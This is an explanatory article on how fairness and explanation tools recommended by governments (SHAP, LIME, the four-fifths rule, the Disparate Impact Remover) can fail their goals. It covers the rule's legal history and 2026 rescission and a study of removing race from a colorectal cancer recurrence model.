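# Faulty AI fixes: fairness and explanation tools that undermine their own goals

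## What fairness and explanation tools do, and when a fix is faulty

A faulty AI fix is a technical remedy for bias or opacity in an AI system that appears to achieve its goal but fails to, or even works against it. Most remedies for these problems are software. Some measure whether a model that screens job applicants or scores borrowers treats groups of people differently, and adjust the model if it does. Others produce an explanation of why a model gave a particular answer. Governments recommend both kinds, partly because someone has to translate a policy's requirement for "fair" and "explainable" AI into something an engineer can compute.

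*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, calls its main finding "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context uses of measurement methods". The phrase "faulty AI fixes" appears in a summary of the report at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and in the introduction to *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, a Tech Policy Press interview with Kaye.

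### Seven tools out of eighteen

Kaye and Dixon surveyed more than 30 items that governments and multilateral bodies had published to help people assess AI systems. They excluded corporate products. Eighteen items fully met their definition of an AI governance tool, which covers questionnaires and written guidance as well as code. Seven of the 18 mention, recommend or incorporate at least one of three methods that scholars had criticised. One is the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US hiring guideline that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The other two, SHAP and LIME, explain a model's individual predictions.

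| Publisher | Tool | What it names | How the method appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChileCompra, Chile's procurement directorate | Standard bidding terms for AI projects | LIME | Suggested as an explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank | fAIr LAC in a box | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | Mentioned, with a workbook section |
| NITI Aayog, an Indian government policy body | Responsible AI approach document, part 1 | SHAP, LIME | Brief mention |
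| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Veritas fairness methodology | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Mentioned as options |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP runs as a plug-in |
| US Government Accountability Office | AI accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | Cited as an example of guidance |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Catalogue of tools and metrics | 15 entries | Listed for visitors to find |

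The table includes Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, both open-source software packages, because Kaye and Dixon traced the 80% threshold into them and into a third package, BlackBoxAuditing. Only the Monetary Authority of Singapore appears to name the rule explicitly. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, put the number at three, apparently by counting the packages.

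The count of seven tools out of 18 establishes less than the headlines suggested. VentureBeat reported that more than a third of the tools "include" faulty fixes, but a tool can mention a fix without using it. Going by the appendix in which Kaye and Dixon list the seven, two put a criticised method into working material: AI Verify, which runs SHAP, and the Inter-American Development Bank's toolkit, which has a workbook section on Shapley values. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has a much less direct connection. Its framework cites AI Fairness 360, a package of ten repair algorithms. The documentation for one of them, the Disparate Impact Remover, cites a 2015 paper that adopts a generalised form of the 80% threshold. An agency could follow the framework and install the package without ever using that threshold.

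The Singapore case is odder because the document that helps put Veritas among the seven also contains a warning much like the critics' own complaint. In that earlier Veritas document, the Monetary Authority wrote that banks could use LIME or SHAP, but cautioned that "these and other explainability techniques may themselves introduce bias".

Kaye and Dixon report "at least 12" OECD catalogue entries with off-label measures in their main findings, but 15 in the appendix. The difference is probably the three packages with the 80% threshold, since elsewhere they count nine entries that feature SHAP and three that feature LIME, which makes 12. The 15 entries also differ in purpose. The catalogue describes one of them, Beta Shapley, as a framework for data valuation, which means it assigns a value to the records used to train a model and doesn't explain decisions.

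The count may also be too low. Kaye and Dixon found SHAP in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, which is not one of the 18. The OECD catalogue has an entry, *ai explainability 360*, for a toolkit that includes both LIME and SHAP, but the entry is missing from the appendix (though it may have been added later). The make-up of the 18 matters more. AI Verify, Veritas, the Inter-American Development Bank's toolkit and the OECD catalogue are the four that Kaye and Dixon class as software, code or catalogues, and all four are among the seven. The other 11 tools are guidance documents, questionnaires and process frameworks, some of which produce a score. A questionnaire that doesn't name any methods can't include a faulty one. The risk is therefore concentrated where governments have gone furthest in turning principles into code.

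"Off-label" comes from medicine, where it means prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. The practice is common and often sensible, but it is dangerous when evidence for the new use is missing. Kaye and Dixon quote a discussion of a 2006 study of 169 common drugs, which found high rates of off-label use with little or no scientific support. In AI, off-label use means applying a measure or tool outside the setting it was made and checked for. The term fits the four-fifths rule well, since the rule was written for American employers and now appears in guidance for Singaporean banks. It fits SHAP and LIME poorly. Kaye and Dixon point out that Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1951 to divide credit among the players of a game, but SHAP and LIME were built to explain models, and people use them for that purpose. The criticism of these two tools is that they explain models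 poorly or that users misread the results, and it needs separate evidence.

### What the OECD and Singapore offer now

Dixon had helped create the OECD catalogue, so the criticism came partly from inside. Andrews reported that Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, said the OECD knew of the concerns and agreed with them, could not vet every tool, and did not endorse or recommend any. The OECD was working on a way for outsiders to report problems. Dixon told VentureBeat at the time that six months of concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvement across the field.

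Nearly three years on, the OECD states in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that its Secretariat vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", while a disclaimer at the foot of the same page says the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". Perhaps the Secretariat checks only the descriptions, not the tools, but the page does not explain this. Many entries were not submitted by anyone. The OECD automatically collects code repositories from GitHub if they rank in roughly the top tenth for copies and bookmarks, then has ChatGPT fill in fields such as purpose and target user, with a review afterwards. Popularity is a poor way to screen out faulty tools. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which some data scientists trusted SHAP-based tools because the tools were popular, without understanding the output.

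In February 2026 the OECD catalogue's entry for SHAP still described it as "a theoretically sound approach for interpreting complex models" and listed 18,717 citations. Its only caution was the general disclaimer. LIME and AI Fairness 360 were still in the catalogue in late 2025. The OECD was adding new tools under the same disclaimer in August 2026.

Singapore has kept SHAP as well. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, a guide to the current version of the toolkit, lists a "SHAP Toolbox" among three explainability tests. The other two, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, show how a model's predictions change on average as one input changes. Developers could still download the SHAP plug-in, AI Verify's *aiverify shap toolbox*, in June 2026. The foundation merged Veritas into AI Verify in April 2025, so two of the seven tools are now one. A month later it extended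 its written framework to generative AI, according to its *AI Verify Testing Framework*. But the fairness, explainability and robustness tests in its software are for traditional machine-learning models, according to its *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*.

None of this tells us whether the tools mislead the people who use them. For that one has to look at what they compute.

### Inside a fairness toolkit

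A fairness toolkit is a software library of metrics that compare how a model treats different groups, and algorithms that change the model, its data or its decisions to reduce the differences. The best-known example has over 70 metrics and 10 repair algorithms, according to OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* entry. To use it, an engineer supplies a table of past cases that records each person's protected attribute (such as race or sex), the true outcome and the model's decision. The library then calculates the metrics, but the engineer has to decide which ones matter.

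The repair algorithms intervene at one of three points.

The earliest place a fairness tool can intervene is the data. An algorithm can give some past records more weight than others until group and outcome are no longer correlated, or it can edit the inputs so that they carry less information about the group, as the Disparate Impact Remover does. Engineers like this approach because they can train any model on the cleaned data. But it offers no guarantee about the resulting model, which may still infer the group from a combination of inputs that each look harmless.

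Fairness tools can also act during training, which adjusts a model to make some measure of error as small as possible. An engineer can add a penalty for differences between groups to that measure. The Prejudice Remover, an algorithm in AI Fairness 360, works this way. In another algorithm of this type, adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model receives a penalty when the second does this well. Both methods require someone to set the size of the penalty. A penalty that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large leaves the model of little use for its original task.

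The last kind of fix leaves the model alone and changes the decisions based on its outputs, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group. This works even on a model bought from a vendor who will not reveal how it works. But it requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and it means treating two people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law may forbid.

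A fix at any of these points can stop working later. As Kaye and Dixon note, adjusting a model after its release can undo the fairness it had at release, and some toolkits cover only the training stage. Measuring a gap between groups also requires recording who belongs to which group, and privacy rules may restrict the collection of that information.

### Why the measures conflict

These libraries define "fair" in several precise ways that conflict with one another. For example, suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 are qualified. A model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group (its true positive rate) and 20% of the unqualified people in each group (its false positive rate).

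| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| Selected in total | 50 | 32 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

*Equalised odds* requires true positive and false positive rates to be equal across groups. The model meets this requirement exactly. A qualified person's chance of selection is the same in both groups, and so is an unqualified person's.

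*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates across groups. The model fails this test because it selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. The selection ratio, B's rate divided by A's, is 0.64, also well below the four-fifths threshold.

*Precision* is the share of selected people who are qualified. The model fails on this measure too, because four in five of the people it picks from A are qualified, but only half of those it picks from B are. A manager who noticed this would have reason to trust the model's choices less for applicants from B, which is a separate fairness problem.

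*Calibration* extends precision to models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies within each group, so that among people given a score of 70%, about 70% turn out to be qualified in both A and B. The model in the table is unlikely to meet this standard. Across both groups, 56 of the 82 people selected are qualified, or 68%. If being selected were treated as a 68% chance of being qualified, that figure would be too low for those selected in A and too high for those selected in B.

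No cleverer engineering will remove the conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR = FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR)

precision = (*p* × TPR) ÷ selection rate

If TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, as equalised odds requires, but *p* differs, the first line gives equal selection rates only if TPR equals FPR. Such a model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than selecting at random. The second line gives equal precision only if FPR is zero, meaning that the model never selects an unqualified person (leaving aside a model that never selects a qualified one). In all other cases, a model that satisfies equalised odds must have unequal selection rates and unequal precision when the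 groups differ in *p*.

Much of the disagreement over which measure should give way is about how far to trust the row labelled "qualified". That row is a fact in the invented example, but in real data it is a record that somebody made, such as a manager's rating, a repaid loan or an arrest. If past managers underrated people from B, more than 20 of them were qualified, and the error rates in the table are equal only when measured against a biased record. Demographic parity does not use that record, which is its main appeal to people who distrust the record. People who think the record is sound object that a rule that ignores who is qualified will pass over some people who are. The toolkit cannot settle this disagreement. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, in a 2020 document that Kaye and Dixon quote, called the choice "a context-dependent ethical question with no objective or universally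 accepted answer".

Even an agreed fairness measure can miss large disparities, depending on which groups the engineer compares. Suppose a model selects 30 of 50 Black men, 10 of 50 Black women, 10 of 50 white men and 30 of 50 white women. The selection rate is 40% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women, so demographic parity holds for both race and sex. Yet the rate for Black women is only 20%. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, and an audit that checks one attribute at a time will miss it.

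Explanation tools are meant to give reasons for a model's predictions, usually as feature attributions. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has made its decision. In an example that Kaye and Dixon use, from a model trained on Californian housing data, the median income of a neighbourhood gets +0.92 and the median age of its houses gets −0.22.

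### Three ways for a fix to fail

A tighter definition of a faulty fix depends on distinguishing a measure from the goal it stands for. Suppose the employer in the table wants qualified people in group B to have a better chance of a job, and tries to achieve this by improving the selection ratio, now 0.64.

**The measure does not improve.** The employer deletes the column that records each applicant's group and retrains the model. Postcode and school are still in the data, and both are proxies, inputs that carry information about the group. The new model selects about as many people from each group as the old one did, so the ratio stays near 0.64. The employer can truthfully say that the model no longer uses the group column, but the change has helped nobody. This failure is the easiest to catch because anyone with the decisions can recompute the ratio.

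**A fix can improve the measure without advancing the goal.** The employer selects 32 people from A instead of 50 and changes nothing for B. The ratio is now a perfect 1.0, but nobody in B has gained a job. Only ten of the 50 people previously selected from A were unqualified, so at least eight of the 18 who lose their places were qualified. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Recomputing the ratio will not expose it, so an auditor has to check how each group's selection rate changed.

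**The fix works against its goal.** Suppose now that the decision is whether to grant a loan, "qualified" means that the borrower would repay, and the lender wants to leave people in B better off. This time the lender reaches a ratio of 1.0 by approving 18 more people in B. The model had refused 68 people in B, only four of whom would have repaid. At least 14 of the 18 new borrowers will default, which can damage a person's credit for years. The measure is again perfect, but most of the people it was supposed to help are worse off than if the lender had left the model alone. To detect this harm, the auditor needs to know what happened to the borrowers afterwards, which no table of decisions contains.

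Explanations can fail in the same three ways. For example, a tool might be judged by how closely its explanations match the model's actual behaviour, when the goal is to help a doctor notice that the model is wrong. An explanation can fail to match the model's behaviour. It can match but make no difference to the doctor's decision, and Kaye and Dixon cite research suggesting that people may not take explanations into account when they decide. Or it can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so that the doctor follows bad advice more often than before, which researchers call overreliance.

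Off-label use, on this definition, is only a warning sign, because a measure may serve a new goal outside its original setting and may defeat its goal even when used exactly as its makers intended. The count of seven tools therefore doesn't show that any of them is faulty. Showing that requires evidence from actual use, which is scarce. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for any sign that the makers had checked whether their tool was usable or effective. Even a hypothetical case study counted, but only 36.3% of the tools, about 82, showed any such sign.

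## The four-fifths hiring rule turned into software

The four-fifths rule is now used further from its original purpose than the other methods Kaye and Dixon criticise. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted together in 1978: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Department of Labor, the Department of Justice and the Civil Service Commission. The Guidelines set out how employers could use tests and other selection procedures without breaking Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination.

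### A first check for enforcement agencies

Under the rule, the agencies would "generally" treat a selection ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", and would "generally" not treat a higher ratio as such evidence. The same paragraph of the regulation lists exceptions in both directions.

A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer had discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap might not count if it was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive had produced an unusual pool of applicants. When there were too few applicants to judge, the agencies could look at a longer period, or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and a group was under-represented in the job, the agencies could infer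 adverse impact from the missing data. These rules covered race, sex and ethnic group, and applied only to employment decisions.

Adverse impact also did not mean that the employer had broken the law. US courts recognise "disparate impact" claims against practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group. The Supreme Court first allowed them in 1971, in a case against a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with the job. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the three steps such a claim now has. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that defence succeeds,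 the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

The four-fifths rule is relevant only to the first of these steps, and does not settle it. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and that the rule's users are "resource-constrained regulators out of court". An agency that oversees many thousands of employers can compute the ratio from four counts and use it to decide where to send investigators.

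### From a paragraph to a formula

Watkins and colleagues follow the rule into computer science, where it became a metric with the name "disparate impact". The definition they examine comes from a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. A data set has disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) ÷ Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

Here C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 marks everyone else. Each Pr term is a group's selection rate, so the left-hand side is the selection ratio. Watkins and colleagues had to rewrite the regulation one phrase at a time to get this formula.

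| In the regulation | In the metric |
|---|---|
| A low ratio is evidence that an agency will generally consider | A low ratio is disparate impact, by definition |
| Selection for a job or promotion | Any yes-or-no decision with a favourable outcome |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group | Two groups, split by any protected attribute |
| Comparison with the group that has the highest rate | Comparison with the majority group |
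| An employer's selection procedure | Whatever rows the data set contains |

Treating the four-fifths rule as a definition rather than as evidence does the most damage, because it discards everything that was supposed to follow the first check. It drops the significance test and the judgement about which test to use. In one San Francisco case, the two sides' experts applied two respectable tests and reached opposite conclusions. It also drops the choice of comparison population, because the formula treats the data set as the population. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn. A lawyer has to decide whether to compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of New York City, and some claims have failed because the comparison group was too broad.

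The metric also leaves out the employer's defence. A freight company that requires a lorry licence may hire women at a much lower rate than men, and it could defend the requirement because nobody can do the job without one. The metric would give this company the same score as one that turned women away for no reason. The formula leaves out less discriminatory alternatives too. If two tests predict job performance equally well, but one produces a selection ratio of 0.82 and the other 0.95, an employer using the first test passes, and the software doesn't prompt a search for the second. In lending, by contrast, Watkins and colleagues note that a bank has to switch if it finds a less discriminatory model while defending its current one.

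The change of comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose 800 applicants belong to the majority and the employer selects 320 of them, or 40%. Two minorities have 100 applicants each, and the employer selects 60 from one and 33 from the other. Under the regulation, the benchmark is the highest rate, 60%. The majority's ratio is then 0.67 and the less successful minority's is 0.55, so both fall below four-fifths. The formula combines the two minorities, giving 93 selected out of 200, or 46.5%. Dividing that by the majority's 40% gives 1.16, so under the formula the data set has no disparate impact. Comparing the less successful minority alone with the majority gives 33 ÷ 40, or 0.83, which also passes.

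To fix this part of the problem, Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing every group's rate by the highest rate and reporting the lowest result (0.55 in this example). But they do not think a better formula would fix the metric as a whole. They want computer scientists to stop calling it "disparate impact", since users may mistake a passing score for a legal conclusion.

### What the threshold misses

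Even with the right comparison group, a fixed ratio gives odd results at both ends of the scale. If an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.80. The regulation covers ratios below and above four-fifths but not exactly four-fifths, which the formula counts as disparate impact. If the employer selects one fewer person from the small group, the ratio drops to 0.60, and the employer goes from borderline to what looks like a serious disparity.

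Chance alone could easily produce this result. If each of the ten applicants had the same 50% chance as everyone else, the employer would still select three or fewer of them about 17% of the time. A strict threshold would therefore flag about one in six even-handed employers of this size. The regulation has an exception for small numbers to cover such cases.

With large numbers of applicants, the opposite error can occur, and a real difference is missed. Suppose 10,000 people apply from each group, and the selection rates are 50% and 41%. The ratio is 0.82, which passes. But the second group has 900 fewer successful applicants than it would have had at the first group's rate. The gap is about 13 times its standard error (the typical size of the random variation), so chance is not a plausible explanation. An agency applying the full paragraph could treat this as adverse impact, since the difference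 is significant both statistically and in practice, but a program that checks only whether the ratio is at least 0.8 would not flag it.

The result of the four-fifths test also depends on which outcome the engineer counts. If a company accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.8. But the rejection rates are 2% and 10%, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be turned away. The selection rate is the natural measure for a job with many applicants and few places. When nearly everyone passes an automated check, such as a fraud screen on benefit claims, rejections cause the harm, and comparing acceptance rates will make almost any gap look small.

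### How the number spread

Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness toolkits in early 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Audit-AI, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it never was. A tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 applied the threshold to data on medical spending. Aequitas extended it to other measures, including false positive rates, so that a group passes if its rate is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. Two groups with false positive rates of 40% and 49% would therefore be treated fairly by this standard, but two groups with rates of 1% and 1.3% would not.

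Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. It labeled the metric a "selection rate ratio", had no suggested threshold, and included a warning about using measures from one setting in another. Even so, Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, could not find one, and used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 instead.

They put the toolkits' combined downloads at more than 600,000 and treat the figure as a sign of how far the problem may extend. But Fairlearn, which they praise, accounts for well over half of those downloads, and downloading a toolkit doesn't mean using the threshold. Their evidence consists of documentation and tutorials, and they don't describe any case in which an employer's or lender's reliance on the metric caused harm.

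### Editing the data until it passes

The 2015 paper also offers a way to remove disparate impact that the formula detects, and AI Fairness 360 includes a version called the Disparate Impact Remover. The idea is that if an input, such as a test score, has the same distribution in both groups, a model can't use that input alone to tell the groups apart.

The method ranks people within their own group. For each rank, it finds the median of the groups' values at that rank, which for two groups can be the halfway point. It then replaces the value of everyone at that rank with this median. The top scorers in groups A and B, for example, end up with the same score.

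A setting called the repair level, between 0 and 1, controls how far the values move. At 0 the data stays as it was, and at 1 the two distributions match. In the simplest version, with λ for the repair level,

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × common value

In the following example, each group has three applicants and the employer selects anyone who scores at least 50.

| Applicant | Original score | Repair level 0.5 | Repair level 1 |
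|---|---|---|---|
| A, lowest | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| A, middle | 70 | 62.5 | 55 |
| A, highest | 90 | 82.5 | 75 |
| B, lowest | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| B, middle | 40 | 47.5 | 55 |
| B, highest | 60 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Selected from A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Selected from B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selection ratio, B to A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At the half setting, the ratio improves only because someone in A loses a place, which is an example of levelling down. At the full setting, someone in B gains a place and the ratio is perfect.

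Whether the result is fairer depends on why the scores differed, which the remover does not take into account. The applicant from A who scored 50 now has 40 and is rejected, while the applicant from B who scored 40 now has 55 and is hired. If the test underrates people in B, perhaps because it rewards familiarity with a certain kind of school, the repair may correct for that. If the test measures a skill that the job requires, the employer has rejected the better-prepared applicant and hired one who may struggle. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence about how people perform in the job can distinguish them.

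The remover also keeps the order within each group. If the test is a poor guide to which people in B can do the job, it is still a poor guide after the repair. The employer will select the right number of people from B but may pass over those who can do the job.

Equal inputs also do not guarantee equal decisions, because the method repairs one input at a time. Suppose half of each group scores high on a test and half scores high in an interview, so neither input needs repair. In group A, the same people do well on both, but in group B, those who do well on one do badly on the other. An employer who requires high scores on both will select half of group A and nobody from group B, which gives a selection ratio of zero.

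An American employer that used the remover to meet a threshold from federal hiring guidance could also break federal hiring law by doing so. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex, and the remover does almost exactly that when the input is a test score. In 2009 the Supreme Court also ruled against an employer that tried to correct a disparity after the fact. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The court held that this was itself discrimination, since the department had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

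### The case for a crude threshold

The original rule still has merit because anyone can check it. A selection ratio requires only the number of applicants and the number of people selected in each group, so an employer can't argue about the choice of statistical model.

Simple counts do catch large gaps. When the EEOC debated its data collection in December 2026, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal cited a waste management company that the agency had sued over its rejection of qualified women as truck drivers. The company's workforce reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years, according to an Associated Press story on WGAU, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement...* (2026). Nobody needs a significance test to see that such a figure deserves an investigation. (These were figures on who worked there, not selection rates, so the case supports simple counts in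 general more than the 80% line.)

A size threshold also avoids a weakness of significance tests. With a million people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% differ significantly, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times. But the ratio is 0.996, and few people would call the difference important. AI systems often make decisions on this scale, so a toolkit that replaced the ratio with a significance test would flag trivial gaps. The Guidelines use both the ratio and significance tests.

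Watkins and colleagues hardly engage with this defence. They leave out the rule's use in regulatory enforcement "for brevity" and consider only its standing in court. This is a large omission, because the rule was made for enforcement. Their argument still holds against a toolkit that treats 0.8 as the definition of fairness, but it is much weaker against an engineer who uses the ratio to decide which models to examine first.

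The rule's opponents in the US government make a different objection, which applies to both careful and careless use. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argued in the December debate that employers who expect scrutiny over disparities have an incentive to "manage" the numbers. The remover gives this worry some support, since it only manages the numbers.

### The Guidelines lose their official backing

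On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It reasoned that employers who can be liable for unequal results, whatever their intentions, will make decisions based on race to avoid that liability. Much of its criticism concerned the requirement that employers who find adverse impact validate the procedure, usually by showing that it predicts job performance. The Office counted 34 "essential" requirements for documenting one type of validation study. It still accepted statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

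The agencies that had adopted the Guidelines then began to drop them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, removed references to them from federal hiring rules but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. That change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Department of Labor deleted its own copy, effective 26 October, through the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), which noted that other agencies could still apply theirs.

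The EEOC's copy mattered most to private employers. The agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The draft reached the White House for review in October, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 8 December the EEOC rescinded "nearly 50-year-old guidelines" on hiring and promotion, according to an Associated Press story on WGAU, and these match the Uniform Guidelines in age and subject. The same day, the agency voted to end the annual workforce reports that had exposed the waste management company. A separate plan to abolish the duty to keep records of selection by race and sex was still a proposal in July.

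Title VII has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose a disparate impact case. Private individuals and state agencies can bring one. Federal agencies are unlikely to, because the EEOC and the Justice Department had already dropped the theory from their enforcement work after a 2025 executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep collecting workforce data and retaining validation records, and considers it an open question whether courts will still look to the Guidelines' validation principles.

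The rescission does not change the software. A threshold in a package or tutorial stays at 0.8 until a developer changes it, and developers who use the number without its exceptions have little reason to notice that the regulation has gone. The number never had legal authority for a bank in Singapore, so the rescission matters more to an American employer. A ratio above four-fifths used to mean that federal agencies would generally not see adverse impact, but the EEOC will no longer offer that limited reassurance once the rescission takes effect. In a private lawsuit, the employer would have to address significance, business necessity and alternatives, which the code never included.

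Even without the four-fifths threshold, the selection ratio is a reasonable way to describe the size of a gap between groups, as long as the engineer also reports how many people the ratio is based on. New York City's bias audit law requires employers to publish such ratios for automated hiring tools but doesn't set a pass mark.

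## Removing race from a cancer prediction model

The simplest way to stop a model from using race is to delete race from its inputs. A growing number of medical specialties have removed it from the formulas doctors use to estimate a patient's risk, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested how deleting race affects models that predict whether colorectal cancer will come back after surgery.

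Doctors can use such a model to plan follow-up, with more frequent scans and visits for patients at high risk. If the model rates a patient as low-risk and the cancer returns, doctors may find the new tumour later, when it is harder to treat. Khor and colleagues considered a missed recurrence much worse than an unnecessary test, so they counted patients as low-risk only if their predicted chance of recurrence within three years was below 5%. About a quarter of patients met this cut-off.

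### Four models of the same patients

The study used records of 4,230 people who had surgery between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health insurer that runs its own hospitals. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

All four models used the same clinical inputs, such as age, tumour stage and the number of lymph nodes examined. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second added them and let their effect vary with tumour stage. The third allowed race to change the weight of every input. The fourth consisted of a separate model for each group.

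Overall, the model without race was well calibrated. Its calibration slope, which compares the spread of predicted risks with the spread of actual ones, was the ideal 1.00. But for Black patients the slope was 1.51, so the model overstated the risk of low-risk patients and understated the risk of high-risk ones. Adding race brought their slope down to 1.09. The third model was worse calibrated overall, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients to estimate so many weights.

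The share of recurrences that each model missed (its false negative rate) also varied by group.

| Recurrences missed | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Race added | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Separate models | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

Without race as an input, the model missed about one in eight recurrences among Hispanic patients, compared with one in 32 among white patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can make predictions worse for minority patients and lead to inadequate care.

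The table also shows that much of the improvement in equality came from levelling down. The separate models have nearly equal miss rates mainly because they miss more recurrences among white patients, and they do no better for Black patients than the model without race. Adding race to a single model did not reduce total misses either, as the overall miss rate was 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it.

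These percentages come from few patients. Based on the recurrence rates, about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, and the model missed roughly six of them without race and five with it. With race included, misses fell from about 15 to 11 among Hispanic patients and from six to one among Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, but rose from seven to 17 among white patients. A difference of one patient is very weak evidence on whether deleting race causes more missed recurrences among Black patients. The calibration result is stronger evidence that the model fitted Black patients badly, since the 95% confidence interval for their calibration slope was 1.08 to 1.93, which excludes the ideal value.

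Adding race also caused more false alarms in every minority group. Among Black patients whose cancer did not return, the share above the cut-off rose from 65.0% to 74.9%. To weigh both kinds of error together, Khor and colleagues calculated each model's net benefit, which at a 5% cut-off treats one caught recurrence as worth 19 unnecessary rounds of follow-up. The model without race scored slightly higher on this measure for Black and white patients, and the model with race for the other two groups. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone intensive follow-up scored higher than any of the four models.

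Khor and colleagues tested predictions on past records, so the predictions didn't affect anyone's care. The study supports keeping race in this model if the priority is to catch recurrences among Hispanic and Asian patients, but the evidence for Black patients is mixed.

### Why deleting a column can fail

Deleting an attribute from a model's inputs can fail because the other inputs still reveal it. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which the other inputs, *x*, exactly determine a person's group, *z*. Then *z* = *g*(*x*) for some function *g*, so any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses the group can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which makes the same decisions without taking the group as an input.

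Real proxies are rarely this complete, but they can be hard to spot. Models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, according to *Bias in vital signs?*. An engineer might think to remove a postcode, but would be less likely to suspect heart rate or blood pressure.

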